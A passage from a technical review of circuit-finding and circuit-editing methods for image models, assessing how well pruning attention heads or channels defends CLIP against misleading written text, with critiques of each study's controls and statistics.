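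Each image shows one photograph of each concept, scaled to 100 by 100 pixels, on a plain 300 by 300 pixel background. The researchers fine-tuned InceptionV1 on 60,000 of these images, 3,000 per class, and drew the test images from different source photographs.

To find the circuit for a concept, the researchers ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 25 images that show the concept twice, such as two tabbies, and searched the network's last three layers. They then applied edge pruning to the circuit and measured accuracy separately on classes that contain the concept and classes that don't. For comparison, they repeated the test on three other sets of channels, each the same size as the circuit: random channels, those with the largest weights, and those most active on the example images.

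On the classes containing the concept, pruning random or high-weight channels had a negligible effect on accuracy. Pruning the most active channels reduced accuracy significantly, and pruning the circuits reduced it much more. On the other classes, pruning either the most active channels or the circuits raised accuracy slightly, because the model no longer misclassified their images as classes with the removed concept. The circuits were therefore fairly specific to the concept and necessary to a degree that depended on their size. The negligible effect of pruning high-weight channels also suggests that weight alone is not a good way to identify circuits.

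The model's wrong answers also help show whether removing a circuit has a specific effect. After the researchers removed the sports car circuit and showed the model a sports car with a loafer, it gave roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer. It still recognized the loafer but no longer recognized the sports car. General damage to the network would have spread the errors over unrelated classes as well.

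This also means accuracy should not fall to zero. Five classes contain a loafer, so a model that sees only the loafer and guesses among them is right one time in five. Petri dishes appear in only two classes, so a model that sees only the petri dish is right half the time. Across all combinations of class and removed concept, perfect removal would leave an average accuracy of 25%.

As the researchers pruned larger tabby circuits, the probability of the correct class gradually fell. A defender would also have to choose how much to prune, since a small edit could leave part of the unwanted signal in place and a large one could remove useful channels. The circuit for each whole class also consisted largely of channels from the circuits for its two concepts, as one would expect if the model combines the concepts to reach its answer.

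CatFish is a favourable case because the two objects never overlap, the background is empty, and the training classes force the network to keep the concepts separate, whereas CLIP's training rewarded it for merging a word with the object it names. The specificity test also covers only the other nine concepts, and no attacker tries to get the removed concept recognised again.

Rajaram and colleagues also tested their 15-channel car circuit in the original InceptionV1. They patched every path in the circuit with activations from a randomly chosen photograph of a banana and measured how much the outputs on sports car images changed. They used Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Patching the circuit had a larger effect than patching random channels, channels chosen by weight, or channels chosen for their influence on the car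 classes. This supports necessity on natural photographs, but the test does not measure specificity because all the test images showed sports cars. The patched values may also have changed the outputs by adding evidence for a banana, not only by removing evidence for a car.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Vi-CD gives the clearest evidence on sufficiency in vision transformers. In a ViT-B model trained on ImageNet, Żukowska and colleagues found circuits that kept almost all of the model's accuracy on their class with fewer than 10% of the model's edges.

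Their test is strict because it preserves only the selected edges. Researchers often use a looser test that keeps every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit. Makou and colleagues found that the looser test raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in language models.

A faithful circuit with under 10% of a network's edges leaves the other edges unexamined, and they may contain another route to the same answer. Circuits found for the same class from different samples had an overlap of 0.6 to 0.8, which suggests that this happens at least in part. Żukowska and colleagues also found that 34.5% of the edges formed a stable core, appearing in at least nine out of ten runs for a class.

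Makou and colleagues studied the same pattern more closely in language models. They extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models, using prompts with groups of words that ranged from rare to common. The circuits differed in structure, but edges found with rare words also helped on common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. They conclude that a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

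An edit that removes one faithful circuit may therefore leave another one working. Suppose a word can reach the class token through heads 1 and 2 together, through heads 1 and 3 together, or through head 4 alone. Removing heads 1 and 2 leaves the route through head 4, and removing heads 2 and 4 leaves the route through heads 1 and 3. The smallest edit that works removes heads 1 and 4, because every route needs at least one of them. Hadad and colleagues prove more generally that the smallest set of components whose removal blocks a behaviour is the smallest set that includes at least one component from every sufficient circuit.

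Their proof assumes that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Real networks may not meet this condition, since some components suppress or cancel others. In another of their examples, one component computes the right answer and two others add signals that cancel each other out. Removing only one of those two spoils the answer, and removing both restores it. Similarly, a defender could stop an attack by removing one component, then make the attack work again by removing a second.

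Nobody can list every sufficient circuit in a model as large as CLIP. Researchers can instead run the search on many samples and remove every edge that appears in any of the circuits. For two circuits of equal size that overlap by 0.6 to 0.8, this removes 11% to 25% more edges than removing one circuit. Each further sample may add more edges, and removing them risks removing something the model needs.

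Removing only the stable core would alter less of the model, but the core may not be necessary in the full model. Vi-CD may have kept an edge only because it had already patched that edge's backup. In the full model the backup still works, so removing the edge may change nothing. Cutting where the routes meet, at the attention heads that write to the class token, is more promising.

### Circuits that change or mislead

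The certified circuits of Anani and colleagues are less sensitive to the choice of example images, one source of instability. On ImageNet, at their best sizes, certified circuits kept 34% of ResNet-101's channels and reached 95% accuracy on their own classes, while ordinary circuits kept 70% and reached 83%. The certified circuits also changed less in most cases when the researchers repeated the search on images from other datasets.

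At the settings used for most of the vision experiments, the guarantee behind these results covers only a single addition, removal or replacement in the set of example images. It applies to which components the search selects and doesn't cover how the network responds to an altered image. The experiments test only whether a circuit is sufficient, so a stable circuit may still be unnecessary.

A circuit can also mislead because somebody has tampered with the model. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained image classifiers to change the circuits that a search finds while keeping the classifiers' performance. Their training objective has two parts. One keeps the new model's outputs close to the original's. The other targets the attribution scores that the search uses to rank connections:

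$$\sum \big[\mathrm{Attr}(\text{originally top-ranked}) - \mathrm{Attr}(\text{other})\big]_+$$

The brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into zero, so the sum is positive as long as any connection that used to rank at the top still scores higher than one that did not. Training reduces this sum. Another term preserves the image that most activates the channel at the end of the circuit.

In a 2024 version of the work, Nanfack and colleagues attacked ten channels in each of three layers of AlexNet, one at a time. The correlation between the old and new attribution scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6, while the final channel kept functioning. The new circuits looked as plausible as the old ones and reproduced the final channel's responses about as well when at least half of the parameters remained, so a test of sufficiency would not have exposed the tampering. The attack worked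 less well when it targeted several circuits at once and had to preserve accuracy.

This attacker can retrain the model, which takes far more access than holding up a piece of paper. The threat applies to someone who downloads a model from an untrusted source and then looks for the circuit to remove. Retraining may also have actually moved the computation to other connections, in which case the search described the new model correctly. Either way, two models with nearly the same behaviour can yield different circuits, so a defender cannot assume that a list of components found in one copy of CLIP applies to a retrained copy. The defender could check by ablating the listed components in the retrained copy and running the attack again.

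### Why passing these tests is not yet security

All of these experiments use images that somebody collected before the edit. Let $f_{-C}$ be the model without circuit $C$, let $x_i$ be an image with correct label $y_i$, and let $\delta_i$ be an attack prepared against the original model. A test on $n$ images measures

$$R_{\text{test}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{-C}(x_i + \delta_i) \neq y_i\big]$$

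where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can study the edited model may choose any allowed change $\delta \in S$, so the error that matters for security is

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta \in S}\, \mathbf{1}\big[f_{-C}(x_i + \delta) \neq y_i\big]$$

If the collected attacks are among the allowed changes, $R_{\text{worst}}$ is at least as large as $R_{\text{test}}$, and it can be 100% even when $R_{\text{test}}$ is zero. Removing a necessary circuit lowers $R_{\text{test}}$, and a random control shows that the choice of circuit caused the drop, but neither result gives an upper bound on $R_{\text{worst}}$.

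Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits that matched the full model on sampled images, then used a verification program to check whether each circuit still matched it on every image within a small distance of the samples. The match held for 46.5% of the circuits on CIFAR-10, 27.6% on a set of traffic signs, 19.2% on handwritten digits and 9.5% on images from an aircraft taxiing task. When they made passing this check a condition of the search, all the circuits passed and were only slightly larger, but the search on CIFAR-10 took about 50 minutes per circuit instead of a quarter of a second, for networks far smaller than CLIP.

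Such a guarantee covers only agreement between the circuit and the model. If a small pixel change fools the model, a certified circuit must also reproduce the model's outputs on that image, within the allowed tolerance. A defender would need to verify that the edited model answers correctly throughout the region. Typographic attacks have no bound $\varepsilon$ to define such a region.

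## What did the first attempts to edit CLIP against misleading text show?

Rajaram and colleagues first presented Cross-Layer Attribution in 2023, at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and released the full paper in April 2024. They write in the abstract that "editing these circuits can defend large pretrained models from adversarial attacks". Their evidence is a single experiment in which CLIP had to tell red traffic lights from green ones. Three other projects from 2022 to 2024 tried to remove the influence of written words in different ways, and include several measurements that the traffic-light experiment lacks.

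### The traffic-light experiment

Rajaram and colleagues put together three sets of images:

- photographs of real red and green traffic lights, which they found by searching LAION-5B, a large public collection of web images, with CLIP itself
- ImageNet photographs with the words "red traffic light" or "green traffic light" written over them in a random size, colour and position
- photographs of real traffic lights with text naming the opposite colour

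The researchers used 50 images to find the circuit and 100 to test the edit. The ImageNet photographs show varied subjects and have mainly the text in common, so a search on them should find the channels that respond to it. The researchers removed this text circuit with circuit pruning, which sets its channels to zero and holds all the others at their original values. They tried this in layers 2, 3 and 4, with different numbers of channels. They don't name the version of CLIP, but the channels and numbered layers suggest a convolutional one.

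CLIP classified 3% of the attacked images correctly before the edit, and 87% after the researchers pruned 6% of the edges in layer 3. On a poster about the same experiment, Rajaram and colleagues add that the choice of layer matters, and conclude that CLIP combines words and pictures in a particular part of the network. The 6% is a share of edges, although circuit pruning silences whole channels.

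### What 3% and 87% mean with two labels

CLIP had only two labels to choose from, and the text always named the wrong one, so an accuracy of 3% means that it followed the text on 97% of the images. A model that ignored the images and guessed would score 50%. Any damage that stopped CLIP from following the text could therefore account for the first 47 of the 84 points gained, even if the damaged model could no longer recognise a traffic light.

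Rajaram and colleagues compared their circuits with random channels in InceptionV1, but they report no such comparison for CLIP. This is a serious gap. Removing random channels usually lowers accuracy or leaves it unchanged, but in this experiment, removing enough of them to scramble the model would have raised accuracy from 3% towards 50%.

Guessing can't explain the other 37 points. If all 100 test images carried an attack, the 95% confidence interval around 87% runs from about 79% to 92%. The most natural explanation is that the edited model responds to the colour of the light. However, because the text was always wrong, a model that tended to pick the colour the text didn't name would also score well. So would a model that always answered "green", if most of the lights were green. Testing the edited model on traffic lights without text would rule out the first alternative, and reporting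 accuracy separately for red and green lights would rule out the second. The researchers had photographs without text, but they don't report the edited model's accuracy on them.

Having only two labels also hides damage to the model's vision. Let $v$ be the advantage that the visible light gives the right colour, and $t$ the advantage that the text gives the wrong one. Suppose the edit removes a fraction $a$ of the first and a fraction $b$ of the second. The edited model answers correctly whenever

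$$(1-a)\,v > (1-b)\,t$$

With $v = 1$ and $t = 3$, the unedited model follows the text. An edit that removes 90% of the text's advantage and 60% of the light's leaves 0.3 for the text and 0.4 for the light, so the model now answers correctly despite losing more than half of the visual evidence. If there were hundreds of labels, another label could easily score higher than this weakened answer.

The experiment also covers only one attack. The researchers searched for the circuit with the same two phrases that they later used to attack the model. The channels they removed may respond to text in general or only to "traffic light" and the names of colours. The researchers did not test whether the edit would stop the word "iPod" on an apple, or whether it would work in any other task. The poster lists as a limitation that the method needs a well-defined set of input images, which means a defender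 must have some idea of the attack beforehand.

The result is still good evidence that one typographic attack depends on a limited set of channels in one model. It provides little evidence about large pretrained models in general, and none about attacks that don't use text.

### Does the object survive underneath the word?

Removing the text helps only if the model still has usable information about the object. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) looked for this information in CLIP's final image vector.

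They first tested whether CLIP has to understand a word to read it. They made pictures of 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of letters, and had CLIP match each picture to the right string out of 20,000. It succeeded for 76% of the real words and 62% of the random strings. CLIP had probably never seen most of the random strings, so it must be able to read letters without relying on meaning. This made it plausible that reading could be separated from recognizing objects.

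To separate them, the researchers trained a matrix $W$ that reduces CLIP's vectors from 512 numbers to 256. They pasted random words and nonsense strings onto ImageNet photographs. Training moved the vector of each altered photograph towards that of the original, and moved pictures of words away from the matching strings. It also penalised

$$\lVert I - WW^{\top} \rVert$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This keeps $W$ close to an orthogonal projection, which drops some directions from the vector and leaves the geometry of the others intact. Without the penalty, accuracy on ImageNet collapsed to 12.9%.

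A more realistic test used 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading words on them, drawn from a set of eight words. CLIP named the object correctly in 49.4% of the photographs without the projection and 77.2% with it. The projection had been trained only on text added by computer, so the benefit carried over to real text. With the projection, the model matched pictures of real words to the right string only 1.4% of the time, so it had lost nearly all of its ability to read. With a second projection, trained for the opposite purpose, the model read well but recognised almost no objects.

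Materzyńska and colleagues found that the projection reduced accuracy on ImageNet photographs without added text from 56.7% to 50.4%. A defender who expects few attacks might reasonably decide that the defense isn't worth losing about six points of accuracy on ordinary images.

Much of the information about the object reaches the final vector even when a word has changed the answer, and a simple linear operation can recover it. This supports one of the assumptions behind circuit editing, although the matrix is not itself a circuit edit, because it acts on the output of the finished network and has to be trained.

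### Removing neurons that respond to text

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removed individual neurons from inside a network, though not from CLIP. They had developed a method called MILAN, which writes a short description of what a neuron responds to. MILAN collects the 15 images that activate the neuron most, marks the regions responsible, and looks for the description $d$ with the highest value of

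$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

$E$ is the set of marked regions, $p(d \mid E)$ is the estimated probability that a person would describe them as $d$, and $p(d)$ is the probability that a person would use $d$ regardless of the neuron. Subtracting the second term, with a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2, makes MILAN favor specific descriptions such as "words and letters" over ones that would fit almost anything. Both probabilities come from models trained on people's descriptions of 20,000 neurons.

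The researchers then built a classifier that text could easily mislead. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on ten ImageNet classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half of the training images. The test images had a random class name in the corner, which was usually wrong. The network classified 58.8% of these images correctly, compared with 69.9% of images without the misleading text.

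MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues removed these neurons one after another, starting with those whose loss did the least harm on ordinary images, though Rajaram and colleagues later described the method as removing all of them. Removing 13 raised accuracy on the attacked images by 4.9 points, which is 44% of the accuracy lost to the misleading text. As a control, Hernandez and colleagues ranked all the neurons by the same measure, whether or not they responded to text, and removed them in that order. This raised accuracy by less than one point, so the descriptions helped to find the right neurons.

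The researchers had used the attacked test images to decide when to stop removing neurons, which a defender facing an unknown attack could not do. So they also tried stopping just before accuracy on ordinary validation images began to decline permanently. This removed eight neurons and gained 3.1 points. The rule probably stops too early, because half of the validation images carried the correct class name, and removing a neuron that responds to text makes the network less accurate on those images.

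The same issue affects the traffic-light result. Rajaram and colleagues compared many combinations of layer and width, and they don't mention using separate images to choose among them. If they chose the combination with the highest accuracy on the test images, 87% overstates the accuracy the edit would achieve on new images.

### Estimating the effect of every component

MILAN can find only neurons that have a recognisable description. In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) use a method called COAR (component attribution via regression) to estimate how each component affects the model's answer without needing to know what the component represents.

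For a single image, COAR removes a small random share of the model's components and records the margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any wrong label. A positive margin means that the model is right. COAR repeats this with many random selections and then fits a linear model to the results:

$$\min_{b,\,w}\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \Big( b + \sum_i s_{ji}\, w_i - f_j \Big)^2$$

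In trial $j$, $f_j$ is the recorded margin, and $s_{ji}$ is 1 if component $i$ was present and 0 otherwise. The constant $b$ is the same in every trial. The weight $w_i$ estimates how much component $i$ adds to the margin. On an attacked image, a component that carries the misleading word should have a negative weight.

Removing components at random can reveal ones that a one-at-a-time test would miss. Suppose the word lowers the margin by 1, and either of two components can produce this effect alone. Removing only one changes nothing, so a one-at-a-time test would give both a score of zero. But if each trial removes a random 3% of components, the second component is also missing in 3% of the trials that remove the first, and in those trials the margin rises by 1. Each component therefore gets a weight of about −0.03, which can be distinguished from zero with enough trials. However, the linear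 model predicts that removing both would raise the margin by only 0.06, when it would actually rise by 1.

Despite this limitation, the estimates were fairly accurate when Shah and colleagues checked them on new random selections of components. In an ImageNet classifier with 5% of its components removed, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.34 for predictions based on removing components one at a time. For CLIP, with 3% removed, the correlation was close to 0.7.

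### From estimates to an edit

COAR-EDIT uses these weights to choose what to remove. It needs a set $T$ of attacked images and a set $R$ of images on which the model should stay the same. In the typographic experiment, $R$ contained the same photographs without the attack. For each component, the method compares the average weight $\mu_i$ in the two sets, taking into account how much the weights vary from image to image ($\sigma_i^2$):

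$$\tau_i = \frac{\mu_i(T) - \mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T| + \sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}$$

The edit sets the $k$ components with the most negative $\tau_i$ to zero. A component that helps equally on clean and attacked images has a score near zero and stays in the model. But the score measures only a difference, so a component can also rank high for removal because it is very useful on clean images and less useful on attacked ones. Shah and colleagues guarded against this by choosing $k$ on separate validation images, both with and without attacks.

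They tested the method on a vision transformer version of CLIP, using photographs that Materzyńska and colleagues had collected. Each component was one row of a weight matrix, for a total of 82,944. This is a much finer division than attention heads, since each head has 192 rows. To find the edit, they placed a block of text in the middle of a few photographs. The number of image pairs is 15 in the paper's main text but 25 in its appendix.

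Removing 300 rows, or 0.4% of the total, had these effects on photographs that the researchers had not used to find the edit:

| Photographs | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attack | 95% | no reported loss |
| With text added by computer | 51% | 89% |
| With real text on or beside the object | 54% | 86% |

The edit recovered 86% of the accuracy lost to computer-added text and 78% of the accuracy lost to real text. This is stronger evidence than the traffic-light result because the photographs show 20 different objects, so guessing would score 5% at most, and general damage to the model could not have produced the improvement. Shah and colleagues also measured accuracy on clean images, and the edit worked on real text even though they had found it using computer-added text.

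The tests were still narrow. The same few words, such as "taxi" and "twitter", appeared in both the computer-added and the real attacks, so the results don't show whether the edit protects against new words. The clean photographs were all of household objects, so they don't show how the edit affects the rest of CLIP's abilities.

Finding the edit also takes a lot of computation. For an ImageNet transformer with the same number of components, Shah and colleagues ran 200,000 random removals per image. At that rate, 15 pairs of images would require six million runs of the model, though in other networks they got nearly as good estimates with a fifth to a half as many runs. The method needs no gradients, and the edited model takes no more computation to run than the original.

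COAR-EDIT has also worked against an attack planted during training. Shah and colleagues trained a small classifier on CIFAR-10 after adding a blue square to half of the airplane images, so it learned to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images reduced accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 components, about 1% of the total, restored accuracy to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by no more than one percentage point. The researchers also examined the removed components, which appeared to respond to the blue square. They do not report a similar check for the 300 rows in CLIP or say which layers those rows came from, so it is unclear whether the rows form a path from the written word to the class token.

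## Can switching off a few attention heads make CLIP ignore misleading text?

COAR-EDIT did not establish how a written word gets from the image patches to the class token. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied that route in *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, then chose attention heads to remove from it. They published a revised version, named Dyslexify, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They edited five sizes of OpenCLIP: Base, Large, Huge, Giant and bigG.

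### Where the word reaches the class token

The researchers took photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and printed the name of a random wrong class at a random position on each. They then trained two linear probes at every layer, one to predict the object and the other to predict the printed word. These probes are simple classifiers whose only input is the class token's vector at that layer.

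The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe did poorly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% accuracy at the last layer in all five models. Attention blocks raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP blocks tended to lower it, so Hufe and colleagues looked for the typographic circuit only among attention heads.

The jump shows when information about the word reaches the class token, but the patch tokens that cover the word could encode its letters much earlier, with help from the MLP blocks, and these probes would not detect that. The probes also don't show that the model relies on the information they detect. A probe can decode the word almost perfectly from Base's final class token, yet Base still names the object correctly in 46.9% of such images.

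### The typographic attention score

To find the heads that deliver the word, the researchers measured how much of each head's attention falls on text. They added words at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that originally contained little text, so they knew which patches the words covered. For head $i$ in layer $\ell$, let $a_t(x)$ be the weight that the class token gives to patch $t$ of image $x$. The typographic attention score is the text patches' share of the attention to all patches, averaged over the set of images $D$:

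$$T_{i,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} a_t(x)}{\sum_{t} a_t(x)}$$

If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on the text patches and 0.2 on the other patches, it scores 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. The text region covers about 21% of the patches, so a head that spread its attention evenly over the image would score about 0.21. In Base, the average head scored 0.27. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, reached three times the average, and the word probe began to improve only after the layers that contain them.

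The score has three weaknesses. It ignores how much attention goes to the class token, so a head that gives 0.98 of its attention to the class token, 0.015 to the text and 0.005 to everything else scores 0.75, although it may pass on very little information. A head that favours the bottom of every picture would also score highly. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* also objects that attention weights show where a head takes information from, but not what that information is.

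Base's highest-scoring head, in layer 6, responds to text wherever it appears in an image. Hufe and colleagues measured the head's total attention to the patches on ordinary images and on versions with text added at random positions. Given one image of each kind, the total is higher for the image with added text 88.7% of the time. Some ordinary photographs also produced high totals, and the researchers found watermarks and copyright tags in them.

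### Choosing which heads to remove

A high score makes a head a candidate for removal, but the head may also carry information about objects. The researchers therefore checked accuracy on ordinary photographs as they built the circuit:

1. Rank all heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Add the highest-ranked remaining head to the circuit, ablate the whole circuit and measure clean accuracy on ImageNet-100.
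3. If accuracy is less than one percentage point below the original model's, keep the head and return to step 2. Otherwise take the head out again.

The first version of the method stopped searching at the first head that failed. The revised version also uses a set of attacked images and can skip a limited number of heads before it stops.

The one-point limit applies to the whole circuit, so whether a head can stay depends on the damage done by the earlier heads as well as its own.

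The selected heads stop writing to the class token but still update the patch tokens, so later computations that depend on those updates can continue. This limits the damage from the edit, but it also leaves information about the word in the patch tokens, where a later head outside the circuit could read it.

The revised circuits range from 8 heads in Base to 29 in Large and Giant. Hufe and colleagues report that the largest share of a model's heads is 10.1%, in Large, based on a total of 288 heads, or 12 per layer. The standard Large design has 16 per layer, or 384 in total, which would make the share 7.6%.

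The two versions of the method found very different circuits. In bigG, the first version removed 59 heads and raised accuracy on ImageNet-100 images with printed words by 15.5 points, while the revised version removed only 26 and raised it by 16.7. Either many of the 59 heads contributed nothing, or removing any of several sets of heads works about equally well.

### A causal test

Hufe and colleagues also varied how much the circuit's heads take from the image. In each head, they set the class token's attention to itself to a chosen value $\alpha$ and rescaled its attention to the patches to make up the rest:

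$$a'_{\text{cls}} = \alpha, \qquad a'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{a_t}{\sum_u a_u}$$

Suppose a head gives 0.2 to the class token, 0.6 to a patch with text and 0.2 to a patch without. With $\alpha = 0.8$, the two patches have to share the remaining 0.2 in the same three-to-one ratio, so the weights become 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The head still favours the text patch, but takes only a quarter as much from it. (One of the paper's figure captions describes $\alpha$ the other way round, as the share that goes to the patches. The equation agrees with the results in the text.)

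The researchers tried eleven values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 on the images with printed words. As $\alpha$ rose, the model gave less probability to the printed word and more to the object, while lowering $\alpha$ made the attack stronger. Changing the effect in both directions gives better causal evidence than a single ablation.

This test also avoids the unnatural values that zeroing can introduce. A head's attention weights must add up to one, even when an image contains no text. In that case, the circuit's heads put much of their attention on the class token. Raising $\alpha$ therefore makes them behave roughly as they do on images without text.

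Hufe and colleagues did not report running the same test or the ablation on an equal number of random heads from the same layers. *Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models*, another ICLR 2026 paper, includes such a control. Removing units selected for their response to written words impaired reading but left general visual and language abilities intact, and removing random units did not have this selective effect.

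The missing control matters less here than in the traffic-light experiment, because guessing among 100 classes would be right only 1% of the time. For typographic attacks, the results strongly support the first premise, that attacks work through components a researcher can identify. They don't show how much better it is to choose heads by attention score than to pick them at random from the later layers.

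### Results in five models

The researchers tested the edit on three collections of real attacks, mostly photographs of objects with misleading notes attached. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (Azuma and Matsui, 2023) introduced the largest, RTA-100, which has 1,000 images in 100 categories. The other two are the 180 photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues and a set of 110 called PAINT. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after the edit. The last column gives the results for ImageNet-100 images with words printed on them.

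| Model | Heads removed | RTA-100 | Materzyńska and colleagues | PAINT | Printed words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8 | 56.3 → 68.3 | 53.9 → 85.0 | 58.2 → 72.7 | 46.9 → 66.8 |
| Large | 29 | 54.4 → 71.0 | 50.6 → 60.6 | 61.8 → 76.4 | 51.9 → 72.2 |
| Huge | 24 | 53.1 → 68.3 | 45.6 → 72.2 | 49.1 → 70.9 | 54.1 → 75.3 |
| Giant | 29 | 50.0 → 62.0 | 57.8 → 67.2 | 55.5 → 71.8 | 46.7 → 68.8 |
| bigG | 26 | 61.0 → 72.9 | 48.3 → 68.3 | 47.3 → 69.1 | 61.9 → 78.6 |

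Accuracy rose in all twenty cases, by between 9 and 31 points. The gains on real photographs are particularly useful evidence because the researchers had ranked the heads using text added by computer. The exact figures for the two smaller collections are less certain. With 180 photographs, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about seven points.

The results also depend on the images used to choose the circuit. Hufe and colleagues report that a much smaller random subset of the training images gives nearly identical circuits. But Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, repeated the search with about 1,280 images and got less stable results. On the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues, the edited Huge model scored 53.9% instead of 72.2%, while Giant scored 75.6% instead of 67.2%. The averages over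 the five models were closer, at 67.6% and 70.7%, but a defender who edits a single model can't rely on the average.

Liu and colleagues also tested a more varied attack, in which an image-editing model added wrong class names as neon signs, billboards, engraved plates and other lettering. When they reran Dyslexify on these images, it raised average accuracy from 57.7% to 72.8%, so the circuit is not limited to plain printed text.

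The edit barely changed how well the models recognised objects in ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-100, the change ranged from a gain of 0.6 points in Base to a loss of 0.7 in Giant. The search had selected heads to keep the loss on this dataset below one point, so other datasets are a better test. On photographs of food, the losses ranged from 0.2 to 1.2 points. On photographs of aircraft, where the model has to tell similar types apart, the worst result was a loss of 1.7 points, in Large. For object recognition, this supports the second and third premises, that the text heads are largely separable from what the task needs and that removing them does little harm. The edited models become much worse at reading, as Hufe and colleagues intended.

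### How much of the attack remains

A successful defence would make CLIP as accurate on attacked images as on clean ones. Hufe and colleagues measured both accuracies on ImageNet-100. They also tried a simple alternative that leaves the model unchanged, but runs a text detector on each image and blurs any writing it finds. The table shows how many percentage points lower accuracy is on attacked images than on clean ones in each case.

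| Model | No defence | Dyslexify | Blurring the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.4 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Large | 27.9 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| Huge | 29.7 | 8.1 | 3.9 |
| Giant | 36.5 | 13.8 | 3.6 |
| bigG | 23.2 | 6.1 | 4.1 |

The edit recovered about 72% of the lost accuracy in four of the models and 60% in Giant. Even a model that could not read would lose some accuracy, because the printed word hides part of the photograph. Blurring the word hides the same pixels and leaves a gap of about four to six points, which is a rough estimate of this loss, though part of it may come from words that the detector missed. Hidden pixels therefore explain only part of the gap that remains after the edit, and less than a third of it in Giant.

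So the word still has some influence, even though nobody designed these attacks to get around the edit. This counts against the fourth premise, that the attacker has no other route to the same error. Hufe and colleagues did not test adaptive attacks, which they consider infeasible because typographic attacks offer no gradient to follow.

Misleading text still affects the edited models, and it does more harm when the visual evidence is weak. On the aircraft photographs, the text reduced the edited Base model's accuracy from 27.7% to 16.2%. The model lost about two fifths of its correct answers, compared with about a ninth on ImageNet-100.

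Blurring gave higher accuracy under attack than the edit in every model, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and changed clean accuracy by less than 0.3 points. Combining the two was no better than blurring alone, apart from a negligible difference in Huge. Blurring adds a step for every image, whereas the edited model needs no extra computation. It also depends on the detector, and words printed in Times New Roman, Georgia or Arial are easy to detect. Hufe and colleagues report no blurring results for the handwritten notes, where a detector might miss more. But on this evidence, blurring is the better defence for anyone who only wants correct labels on images with printed text.

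### Defense-Prefix, a trained alternative

Azuma and Matsui's method, Defense-Prefix, changes the labels and leaves the image network untouched. It learns one vector, which works like an invented word, and inserts it before the class name, so "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [learned vector] dog". The image of a dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse" still has an embedding close to that of "a photo of a mouse", but the learned vector moves the "mouse" label away from images that merely contain the word.

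Training uses pairs of images, one ordinary and one with a wrong class name written on it, and minimises

$$L = L_{\text{defence}} + \lambda L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term is small when the model classifies the attacked image correctly using the new labels. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the ordinary image with the old labels and with the new ones. It penalizes a vector that changes what the class names mean. Azuma and Matsui set $\lambda$ to 3.

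In their tests on a small CLIP model, average accuracy on three collections of real attacks rose from 46.8% to 64.5%, and average clean accuracy on ten datasets fell from 61.6% to 60.9%. On the same datasets, the projection from Materzyńska and colleagues reached 63.6% accuracy on real attacks but reduced clean accuracy to 49.5%.

Defense-Prefix also lets a company keep the vectors it has already computed for millions of images, which it would have to recompute after editing the image network. However, the image vectors still contain the misleading word, so the method can help only when a system compares images with written labels that the defender can change.

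Hufe and colleagues compared Dyslexify with Defense-Prefix on the Large model. Dyslexify gained more on RTA-100 (16.6 points against 7.8) and PAINT (14.6 against 10.0), but Defense-Prefix gained more on the photographs from Materzyńska and colleagues (32.2 against 10.0). In clean accuracy, Defense-Prefix did better on ImageNet-100, whose images it had trained on, and on food, but it lost more on aircraft (3.4 points against 1.7).

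Liu and colleagues trained Defense-Prefix for all five model sizes, so the comparison doesn't depend on a single model, which could favor either method by chance. On average, their rerun of Dyslexify scored 3.4 points higher than Defense-Prefix on RTA-100 and 2.3 points higher on PAINT, with no real difference on the third collection. Average clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was nearly the same, at 81.3% for Dyslexify and 81.4% for Defense-Prefix.

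Dyslexify avoids training, but this does not always save time. When Dyslexify and Defense-Prefix both used all the ImageNet-100 training images, Dyslexify took about one hour for the Base model and Defense-Prefix about four, but both took six and a half hours for the Large model. Dyslexify needs less memory. It ran on every model size with a single 24-gigabyte graphics card, whereas Defense-Prefix ran out of memory on models larger than Large.

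### Skin lesions

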